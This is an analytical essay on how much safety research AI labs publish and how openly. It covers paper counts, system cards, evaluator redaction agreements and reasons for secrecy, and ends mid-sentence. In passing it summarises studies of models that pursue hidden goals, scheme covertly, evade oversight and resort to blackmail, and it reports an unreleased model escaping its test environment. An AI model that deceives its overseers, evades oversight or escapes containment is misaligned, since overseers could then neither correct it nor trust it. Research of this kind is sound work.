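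Google DeepMind published more safety papers than any university in the study, while the other companies look less dominant by paper count. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the universities. Much of each company's total came from a few papers on training models with human feedback.

Strauss and colleagues chart the companies' safety papers by topic and year. They report that work on alignment and on testing and evaluation accelerated, while interest in ethics and bias declined. Research on policy and on the effects of released products stayed rare throughout. The increase in alignment and testing is the best evidence that the companies published more safety research in absolute terms, though it doesn't show how much each lab contributed.

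Part of the increase could also come from changing vocabulary. "Alignment" became much more fashionable after ChatGPT, so a team that once described its work as "improving dialogue quality" might now write "alignment" in the abstract, and the keyword search would count its paper.

The researchers' main complaint is that companies neglect what happens once people use their products. They searched all the generative AI papers for words related to subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, and found matches in 67 company papers (4%) and 217 university papers (6%). Their own summary, the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), claims on this basis that 96% of the companies' safety output covers only the stages before release, although the 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers.

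The figures don't support that claim, because the 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, most of which are not about safety. The search terms were also narrow. A paper counted as medical only if it mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so the search could miss one about patients or diagnosis. When Strauss and colleagues had two language models examine the papers on testing and evaluation, the models judged that between 15% and 35% dealt substantively with released products. The share was similar for companies and universities. Companies may well neglect the subject, but the 96% figure overstates how much.

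### Safety research across the field

A lab that doubled its safety papers between 2020 and 2025 would still have fallen far behind the field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to mid-2026. Its figures are close to Silva's for ten conferences:

| Year | Safety papers at three conferences | Share | Safety papers at ten conferences | Share |
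|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |

In 2026 the share rose again, to 8.3% at ICLR and ICML. The agreement between the two studies is reassuring, but it is not independent confirmation, because they cover many of the same papers, both used models from DeepSeek, and sorted safety research into very similar topics.

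The number of safety papers rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, when it more than tripled in both series. The total number of papers grew by only about a third, so the rise reflects a change in what researchers submitted or in how they described it.

ETO's estimates cover far more publications than the conference counts and use a broader definition of safety. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, with annual output growing by 312%. Safety still made up only about 2% of all AI research, about twice its share of just under 1% at the three conferences between 2019 and 2023. ETO's series looks lower than the recent conference figures mainly because it ends before the 2024 jump.

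The denominator is also very broad. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts medical applications alone at roughly 10% of English-language AI research, and few of those papers could count as safety research. ETO treats all its safety figures as estimates because its classification model produces some false positives.

China's part in this research is harder to measure. ETO's summary *AI safety* reports that 36% of safety articles from 2017 to 2022 had American authors and 12% had Chinese authors, but ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese. Neither Delaney and colleagues nor Strauss and colleagues included a Chinese company, so their work can't show whether Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek published more safety research as they released more models.

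The topics of safety papers changed as their number grew. In Silva's data, interpretability and related work grew about twentyfold, from 19 papers in 2020 to more than 400 in 2025. Its share fell from 56% of 34 safety papers to 33% of 1,282 because other topics grew faster. Research on attacking, defending, restricting and testing models rose from 18% to 60% of safety papers over the same period.

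The same thing happened to an even smaller topic, agent foundations, which is the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals. Its share of safety papers fell from 18% to 0.6%, although the number of papers rose from six to about eight. There were only 34 safety papers in 2020, so a handful of authors could change that year's percentages, and the earliest shares are a poor baseline.

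These conferences publish few papers on some of the dangers that companies discuss most. Silva found 28 papers in six years on control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous abilities, and biological risks combined. The other classification, which covers a longer period but only three conferences, includes 55 papers on dangerous abilities and 34 on scheming. These counts are weak evidence of how much of this work the labs do, because much of it appears outside the conferences.

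### Counts for individual labs up to 2026

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* also counts safety papers by individual lab. It searched the papers' opening pages and acknowledgements for a list of safety organisations and funders, then used a language model to check each match. Google DeepMind appeared as an affiliation on 107 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together, the three labs contributed to at most about a tenth of the safety papers at these conferences, since some papers may have involved more than one of them.

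DeepMind's count falls from 107 to 42 if it includes only papers led by the company's own researchers. Lab employees often advise students or fellows who do most of the work elsewhere. Under this stricter rule, MATS, a training programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, ranks first with 48 papers. The rule changes the results more than fractional counting usually does, and it affects a comparison with Delaney and colleagues, who also required the first author to have a lab affiliation unless the company listed the paper on its website.

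These totals combine more than seven years, so they can't show whether a lab's output rose. The yearly figures cover all the listed organisations and funders together, most of which are not companies. These groups produced or funded five of the nine safety papers in 2019 (56%) and 150 of 954 in 2026 (16%), so their output grew thirtyfold while their share fell. People outside the established safety organisations wrote most of the additional papers. The search missed an estimated 10% of the connections, far too few to reverse this result.

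Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tried to estimate how the safety share of each lab's research changed up to the end of 2025. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's website, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's publication index, and used a language model to classify them by title alone. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic.

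The data are too thin to establish the surprising fall in safety research's share of Anthropic's publications. Finke notes that the margins of error for the three labs overlap or nearly overlap. He also suggests that Anthropic's product teams may have started to publish more, in which case its safety research could have grown while its share fell. OpenAI's 59 posts over a decade are a small selection of its work, since Cottier and colleagues found 163 OpenAI papers up to mid-2023.

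Readers of the forum copy of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found a more serious problem, which is that Finke had not included the separate alignment website where Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts. If Anthropic moved such posts there over time, its measured safety share would fall even if it kept writing the same number. Another reader pointed out that DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its language models, which lowers its safety share relative to the other two labs.

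The same reader doubted that anyone could answer Finke's question from public data, because labs seldom publish work that improves their most advanced models. Suppose a lab completes 100 safety projects and 900 capabilities projects, and publishes 50 of each. Safety makes up 50% of its publications but only 10% of its projects. If the lab then withholds another 25 capabilities papers, the published safety share rises to 67% without any change in the research. This share is therefore a poor guide to how a lab divides its effort, and it becomes less reliable as the lab grows more secretive.

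### Work that also improves products

Human feedback is the largest and most disputed category in Delaney and colleagues' list. They themselves think the greatest benefit of these techniques is more helpful models. Conmy thought they had defined the category much too broadly, including nearly any paper on the later stages of training that mentioned "aligning" something.

Strauss and colleagues' definition is open to the same criticism. Their alignment category includes making systems "functional, helpful, and harmless", so a paper that dealt only with making a chatbot more helpful might qualify. Companies have good reason to do such work for their customers, and counting it as safety research can make ordinary product development look like work done for the public's benefit.

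But leaving out the whole category would also remove research with little immediate commercial value, such as work on "debate", in which two AI systems argue so that a human judge can assess answers too difficult to check alone. It would be fairer to split the category into methods already used in commercial models and methods for supervising future systems.

Removing all 31 human-feedback papers leaves 49, and interpretability becomes the largest topic with 39% of those. Removing every topic with possible product benefits would leave only eight of the original 80, because Delaney and colleagues also see such benefits in interpretability, robustness, safety evaluations and honest AI. Usefulness to a company is therefore a bad test of whether research concerns safety. A better test is whether the researchers set out to reduce a particular harm and measured whether they succeeded.

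The growth at conferences does not depend on this dispute. Silva counted 398 papers on alignment training, the nearest equivalent, over the six years. Even if all of them appeared in 2025 and were excluded, that year would still have 884 safety papers, or 4.4% of the total, compared with at most 0.5% in 2020. The safety share would have risen about ninefold instead of thirteenfold.

The same calculation for the labs would need each lab's safety papers by year and topic. Delaney and colleagues' list of papers would allow it for 2022 to mid-2024, but two and a half years is short for a trend, and the merger would still affect the DeepMind figures. In Strauss and colleagues' longer series, leaving out alignment would remove one of the two fastest-growing topics. The other, testing and evaluation, has a similar problem because it includes benchmarks of what models can do.

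## Is the safety research itself as open as the capabilities research?

Labs usually explain their safety studies more fully than they explain how they build their main models. But outsiders often can't repeat the experiments because the labs ran them on models that nobody else can use. In 2025 and 2026, former staff and outside evaluators also complained about companies withholding findings or wanting to control them. Almost all of the evidence comes from individual cases. There seems to be no published count of where each lab's safety work appears or how often it comes with code and data.

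### Where the work appears

A lab can submit a safety paper to a conference, post it on arXiv or publish it only on its own website. Anthropic has two sites for safety research. Transformer Circuits carries long interpretability articles, often with interactive diagrams, and Alignment Science carries mostly shorter reports on detecting and preventing misbehaviour. OpenAI has an alignment research blog, and Google DeepMind's safety researchers post some of their work on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site.

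The same partners can publish their joint work in several of these places. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, links to three joint projects with OpenAI in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). One link leads to arXiv, one to OpenAI's alignment blog and one to a website made for the project. A search of arXiv would find only one of the three projects, unless the other two also have copies there.

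Suppose a lab finishes 20 safety studies in a year. It posts 12 on arXiv, five of which also reach a conference, and puts the other eight only on its website. A researcher would count five studies by searching conference proceedings, 12 by searching arXiv, and 20 by searching both arXiv and the lab's website.

Delaney and colleagues counted only papers, and they call the omission of unpublished work and other public work a potentially significant limitation. One explanation they give for the missing work is that researchers may not want to go through the process of writing a paper. Anthropic contributed to 51 safety papers at three leading conferences over about seven years, so some of its research is peer reviewed. The proportion can't be calculated without a matching count of the work on its two websites.

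Research published only on a company's website may still get some outside scrutiny. For example, Anthropic published its 2022 article on toy models of neural networks with comments and replications by outside researchers. Anthropic chose whom to invite, however, whereas conference authors cannot choose their reviewers.

### Four papers and their materials

Four papers from 2025 show how much the available materials can differ:

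- In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to discover it.
- In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against deception. Covert rule-breaking by o3 fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%.
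- In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Google DeepMind researchers presented 16 tests of whether a model can get round oversight and reason about its own situation.
- In *LlamaFirewall*, Meta researchers described software that screens an AI agent's inputs, plans and code for signs of an attack.

| Paper | Models | Prompts | Data | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, hidden objectives | Not released | Partly | Not released | Not released |
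| OpenAI and Apollo, anti-scheming | Trained versions not released | Partly | Example transcripts | Not released |
| Google DeepMind, stealth | Available through APIs | Yes | Test tasks | Yes |
| Meta, LlamaFirewall | Detection models downloadable | Yes | Partly | Yes |

The papers with public code offer tests or tools, which aren't much use unless other people run them, while the papers without it report what happened when a company trained its own model. Whether the code is public may therefore depend more on the kind of research than on the lab. Anthropic, for instance, released the code for its 2025 study of AI agents that resorted to blackmail. Four hand-picked papers can't establish which kind of research is more common.

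Anthropic researchers later built and released a model similar to the one in the hidden-objectives study, using Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can now practise the same kind of audit, though not on the original model.

### Why a full description may not be enough

The hidden-objectives experiment also tested how much access mattered. Three of the four teams discovered the model's secret goal. The team that failed could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer would, while the others had its weights and training data.

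Outsiders need different kinds of access for different experiments. Interpretability researchers need the weights, because they study the numbers inside the network. Anyone repeating a training experiment needs an earlier version of the model, the training tasks and enough computing power. A study of how a model reasons needs its raw chain of thought, the text it writes to itself before answering. OpenAI shows its customers only a summary of this text. Companies also retire old models, so an experiment that anyone could run through an API may become impossible a year or two later.

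Another team can try the published method on an open-weight model instead. If it gets the same result, the finding is probably general. A different result is harder to interpret. If a university applied the anti-scheming training to an open model and reduced deception from 13% to 8%, compared with the 0.4% OpenAI reported for o3, the original result might have been a fluke, the university might have made a mistake, or the method might work better on o3. Only someone with access to o3's training could determine which explanation was right.

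Some results concern models that the public has never used. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*, includes an unreleased "Model 2". It scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Outsiders cannot check Model 2's figure without the company's permission.

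An earlier Anthropic risk report, from February 2026, argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the report with some access to unpublished material. In the updated version of its review, METR notes that much of the report's evidence came from private tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey. In the original review's executive summary, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion, partly because of METR's own tests of the model. A reader with only the published summary would have had little chance of noticing the miscounted answer.

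### System cards

Much of what labs disclose about safety appears in system cards. Most paper counts, including the one by Strauss and colleagues, exclude these, so a lab could publish hundreds of pages of safety tests in a year without raising its total.

The cards have become much longer. OpenAI's April 2022 card for the image generator DALL·E 2 was a web page about explicit images, bias and disinformation. Its GPT-4 card in 2023 had about 60 pages, with examples of harmful answers before and after the company added safeguards. In 2024 companies began using the cards to report tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, under their new safety frameworks. Anthropic's card for Claude 3 that year had about 40 pages. The Claude 4 card in 2025 had about 120, including long sections on whether the model deceived or sabotaged its users, and the card for Claude Opus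 4.6 in February 2026 had more than 200. These are a few prominent examples, and nobody appears to have measured the length of every lab's cards.

Test results and construction details have different uses, so a company can publish more of one while withholding the other. A rival trying to copy a model would learn much more from its mixture of training data than from the fact that it refused 98% of dangerous requests. Newer models also need more tests, because a model that can browse the web and run programs can do harm in ways a simple chatbot can't. A card may grow by 50 pages for this reason alone, while its section on training remains a paragraph long. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gave Anthropic four of 30 points for disclosing how it built Claude 4, the subject of that 120-page card.

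Smaller developers tend to have the opposite gap. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, which are short descriptions that developers post with their models. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and compute requirements, while several categories important for safety appeared in fewer than half. The count doesn't show that these developers fully explained their methods. "Compute requirements", for example, can mean the hardware needed to run a model rather than the compute used to train it.

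System cards, even long ones, are also hard to compare. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) points out that most are PDFs or web pages without a standard structure that software could read. Most cover the model but omit other parts of the product, such as access controls and data logging, and few record failures after release. If a company changes a test between two cards, a reader may be unable to tell whether the new model is safer or the test is easier.

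### What outside evaluators may publish

Evaluators can examine material that a company won't release and publish their conclusions. How much the public learns depends on the evaluators' agreement with the company.

Under earlier arrangements, METR had to submit certain reports to the companies for approval. It had more freedom in a pilot in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, no company could veto the public report, but each could remove its own non-public information. A company could also leave the pilot without METR disclosing it, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions, including how hard it resisted redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible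 nor particularly relevant.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two unnamed people, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside them could take trade secrets to rivals. Another source told Reuters that information the labs regard as secret can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risks.

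Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when the cuts were large.

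The agreements that the evaluators have since described are less restrictive than the companies' reported demands, though all of them allow redactions:

| Evaluator and company | What the company can keep out | What the evaluator can disclose about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR, with Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended heavily on them |
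| Apollo Research, with OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce, with OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Apollo Research's terms, given in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), bar it from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

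In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit research lab Transluce says it will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the public will see no results from that model. The complete findings will go to the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the evaluators discover a serious problem in an unreleased model, they can therefore report it to OpenAI and the committee but not to the public.

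NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who say the programme falls far short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group called Nightingale, complained that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such work yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research said early in December that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training", and that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

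Universities often face similar limits. Strauss and colleagues write that academic partnerships with AI companies typically restrict access tightly and require the company's approval to publish. The company may therefore have reviewed an academic paper based on its data, and readers might never know.

### Redactions at Anthropic

METR's work with Anthropic in autumn 2026 is the best-documented case so far. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters for safety because faster development could leave less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk openly. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence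 it could and could not discuss.

This table shows where the gaps are, but readers can't judge whether the missing evidence supports the conclusions. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other specialists might have interpreted it differently.

METR also saw a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but left out the uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"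 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Redaction doesn't always hide something readers need. METR received unredacted material for its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report and considered the company's redactions justified on balance. Too few reviews have been published to calculate how often companies redact important evidence, or whether they do it more than they used to.

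### OpenAI's economic research

The main dispute about social-impact research concerns AI's effects on jobs and the economy. In December 2025, WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* cited four unnamed people who said that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing negative findings and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September and joined METR, according to Gizmodo. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

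OpenAI told WIRED that it had only expanded the team's scope. It defended the team's analysis as rigorous and said that it covered disruption as well as benefits. After Cunningham left, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon argued in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*. Kwon wrote that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes" (quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*).

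These accounts don't identify a finished study that OpenAI suppressed, and the four people may have shared the same view of a disagreement inside one team. The company's reply doesn't settle the question either, since a team can expand its scope and still avoid certain results. Counting papers wouldn't help, because OpenAI was still publishing some research. In the month Cunningham left, it released a large study of how people use ChatGPT, with Cunningham as a co-author. To test the claim, researchers would need a list of the team's projects, including abandoned ones, and a record of which had unwelcome results.

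### Reasons to publish and reasons not to

Safety methods are unusually valuable to share. If one lab discovers how to stop a model from deceiving its users and other labs adopt the method, their customers benefit too. Publication also lets outsiders find flaws in a safeguard before companies rely on it. Delaney and colleagues point out that labs also have a selfish reason to publish, because a reputation for safety attracts staff and customers.

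The same researchers explain why a responsible lab might keep some of this work private. A detailed study of how attackers defeat a safeguard can show other attackers what to try, whereas most interpretability research is relatively harmless to publish. Their count of 19 papers on interpretability and ten on robustness therefore may not reflect how much research labs did on each, since labs could have withheld more of the robustness work. They also note that publishing techniques that also improve capabilities could help competitors or foreign governments.

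Anthropic makes a similar case in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It says some safety-relevant information could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, including details of compute and training. Its answer is to show this material to evaluators, who publish their reasoning and conclusions.

Fear of misuse and commercial sensitivity justify different amounts of secrecy. Fear of misuse is a good reason to withhold a working attack on a safeguard, at least until the company has fixed the weakness, but a weak reason to hide how often the safeguard failed. Commercial sensitivity could justify withholding nearly anything about a company's best model, including evidence that the model is dangerous. Anthropic's stated reason for the autumn redactions combines the two. Slowing down other developers might make the world safer and would help Anthropic, so outsiders can't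 tell which consideration mattered more. If evaluators listed every redaction with the company's reason for it, as METR has partly done, researchers could count how often companies give each reason.

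## Why did publication change, and can the counts tell?

In 2018, well before it had a product to protect, OpenAI wrote in its Charter, a statement of principles, that it published most of its AI research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this. It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. When it withheld the details of GPT-4 in 2023, it cited competition as well as safety.

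Most statements by companies and their staff since then point to competition as the stronger reason. Paper counts alone can't confirm this, because a company will publish less whether it fears its rivals or has moved its researchers to product work.

### From the Charter to GPT-4

OpenAI first acted on the Charter's warning in February 2019. It published a small version of GPT-2 and a paper on the model, but withheld the full version, the dataset and the training code because people might use them to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the decision an experiment and admitted that some outside researchers could reproduce the work. In May the company released a larger version and gave the two largest to selected partners in AI and security.

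OpenAI released the full model that November, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its partners had found that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But survey respondents rated the credibility of the largest model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest model's, so withholding the last version probably prevented little. MIT Technology Review reported that Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had built an open copy of GPT-2, argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying.

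In the same year, OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary. Microsoft invested $1 billion in it at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, according to The Fletcher School at Tufts University. Microsoft therefore stood to lose money if a rival copied OpenAI's work.

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI said it was withholding details of how it had built the model because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe…'*, that the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment". He said safety would become an important reason later, as models became more capable.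 In an interview with The Verge that week, quoted in Fortune (2023), he said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong", and emphasised the danger of very powerful AI.

### Google's reviews and embargoes

Google's first reported restrictions concerned its reputation. In 2020 it began a "sensitive topics" review, which asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before studying subjects such as face analysis or the categorisation of people by race, gender or politics. Dave and Dastin's Reuters report, *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), found that Google had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. The report also found that the review covered dozens of other subjects, including the oil industry, China, location data and bias in Google's own services.

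The next restrictions were commercial. In May 2023 the *Washington Post* reported that Google would turn new AI research into products before publishing papers on it, reversing its usual order (summarised in Engström 2023). Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had introduced the policy. In April Google had merged Brain and DeepMind, a step Alba and Love (2023) described as its latest move to avoid falling behind in AI.

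By early 2024 this kind of secrecy was common. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* that the top AI companies were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing altogether. Anthropic told him that it was still committed to publishing all its safety research but held back capabilities findings for competitive reasons. This is the clearest statement by any of the main labs that it treats the two kinds of research differently.

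The most detailed account of a publication policy appeared in the *Financial Times* on 1 April 2025. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They described three kinds of control:

- DeepMind could hold certain papers back for six months. It also required several approvals before publication, as *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarises the report.
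- It blocked some papers entirely, including ones with sensitive information about Gemini or comparisons that made Gemini look bad, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.
- It also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, as Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* notes. ITdaily adds that DeepMind sometimes blocked work of this kind to avoid looking hostile.

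One current researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now" (quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*). DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research and was balancing its commitment to science against its strategic interests. The newspaper's sources were anonymous scientists, some of whom had left over the restrictions, so they may have emphasised the worst cases. But DeepMind acknowledged that the policy had changed, so the dispute is mainly about how many papers the change affected.

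Safety documents were late that spring too. In February Google (2025) had promised to keep publishing reports on what it learned about responsible AI. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available without its safety report. British lawmakers later accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay, according to Nolan (2025).

### Changes in 2026

In August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and became its chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and now reports directly to Google's chief executive. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling…* (Nolan, 2026) cites engineers who said the lab was losing some of its independence. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. If the engineers are right, pressure to put products ahead of papers will probably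 grow.

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its largest training efforts the same month and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. The decision was about research rather than publication, but it could change what the company has available to publish.

In October, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) listed "OpenAI's preprint dump" and a cap on preprints at arXiv among the week's news. A batch of preprints can sharply raise a company's yearly count even if none of them describes its main models. A cap could lead companies to post some papers on their own websites instead of arXiv. Either effect would make the 2026 counts hard to compare with those of earlier years.

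### Why companies publish at all

Publishing takes staff time and gives ideas to rivals, so a company needs something in return, such as help with recruitment. Albergotti writes that technology companies attracted academics with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. Yue (2023), in *I, Google*, cites earlier research suggesting that some scientists accept lower pay so they can keep publishing.

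Researchers may also do more influential work at a company. Yue studied 3,965 AI researchers who held university and company posts at the same time, and compared the papers each person wrote with their university team and with their company team. Papers with company involvement received 12% to 44% more citations, depending on the calculation. The raw gap at top conferences was much larger, as papers involving companies averaged 115 citations and other papers averaged 38. Yue attributes most of that gap to companies hiring strong researchers.

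A lab that restricts publication should therefore have to pay more or lose people. ITdaily reported that some scientists left DeepMind over the restrictions. But when Nolan asked DeepMind staff in 2026 why colleagues were leaving, they mentioned aggressive offers from rivals, frustration at being behind, and the chance to own shares in companies about to go public. Publishing may have become less important for recruitment now that labs can offer researchers so much money.

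Publishing can also spread a company's methods. In 2004 two Google engineers published a description of MapReduce, the company's system for running a program across thousands of machines. The London Review of Books (2025) calls it astonishing that Google published its answer to such a central problem. Programmers elsewhere built a free version, Hadoop, which became widely used. Google could then hire people who already knew the approach, although its competitors could hire them too.

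Patents can solve this problem by letting a company reveal an invention and still charge others for using it. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, told *Science* in July 2026 that this works for drug companies but that AI companies have learned they often gain little from disclosure. Celina Zhao interviewed him for a story about Ioannidis and colleagues' study of AI start-ups, and Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations…* reproduces much of that story. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta gave the example of the Transformer. Google patented parts of it, but Abdalla doubted that anybody was paying for them. One likely reason for the difference is that anyone can buy and analyse a copied drug, while a copied training method may leave few traces outside the company that used it.

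Abdalla attributed the shortage of papers more to these incentives than to a failure to respect scientific norms. "It's not the company's job to advance science, right?" he said. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, pointed out that start-ups work much faster than peer review, which can take years. He called the result the "blogification" of research, in which companies announce models and release code or data through blog posts and technical reports. He thought the choice between journals and blogs matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check the work and build on it.

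### What each explanation predicts

These accounts suggest five reasons why the published record might have changed. Each should leave a somewhat different pattern:

| Explanation | Paper counts | Detail | Code and weights | Delay | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Fall for work related to main models | Falls for anything a rival could use | Best models withheld | Longer for valuable findings | Rises |
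| Concern about misuse | Fall on dangerous subjects | Falls for anything an attacker could use | Withheld until the risk seems low | Longer for work on attacks | Rises, except for work on attacks |
| Researchers moved to products | Fall among the people who moved | Little change in papers that appear | Less code, because fewer people have time to prepare it | Irregular | Depends on who moved |
| Legal exposure | Fall on sensitive subjects | Falls mainly for training data | Datasets withheld, code less affected | Longer for sensitive subjects | Falls for work on bias and social harm |
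| Posts and reports instead of papers | Fall in catalogues but not on websites | Could go either way | Little change | Shorter | Falls in catalogues if safety work moves first |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same lab, or even the same paper. For example, a company could keep its training data secret to avoid lawsuits and its model's size secret to avoid helping rivals.

### Competition or misuse?

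Competition is the best single explanation for why companies published less detail about their flagship models. Knowing how many parameters GPT-4 has could help a rival plan its own training run, but it wouldn't help a criminal who wants to use the model for fraud. Sutskever's remark to Kahn is also strong evidence, because safety would have been a more flattering reason to give.

The order of events suggests the same conclusion. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 Charter that it would publish less, yet in 2020 it disclosed more about how it built GPT-3 than it had about GPT-2. At that stage, concern about misuse limited who could have the models, but not how much OpenAI's papers disclosed about them. OpenAI and Google stopped publishing such details in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT showed how valuable these systems could be.

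But the models were also becoming more capable, so the timing doesn't rule out concern about misuse. Details that would help a commercial rival would also help a hostile government train its own model. A lab worried about competition would therefore omit almost the same details about its flagship models as a lab worried about misuse, and either lab would withhold its best weights.

Competition also doesn't explain why rival companies behave so differently. Ioannidis and colleagues found that Chinese start-ups consistently published more papers than American ones, and DeepSeek released its strongest model when it was trying to win users from better-known companies. Perhaps a company with less to lose gains more from openness. But being behind is evidently not enough to make a company open, since DeepMind tightened its rules when investors were worried that Google had fallen behind OpenAI.

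The best test would use findings that matter to rivals or attackers, but not both:

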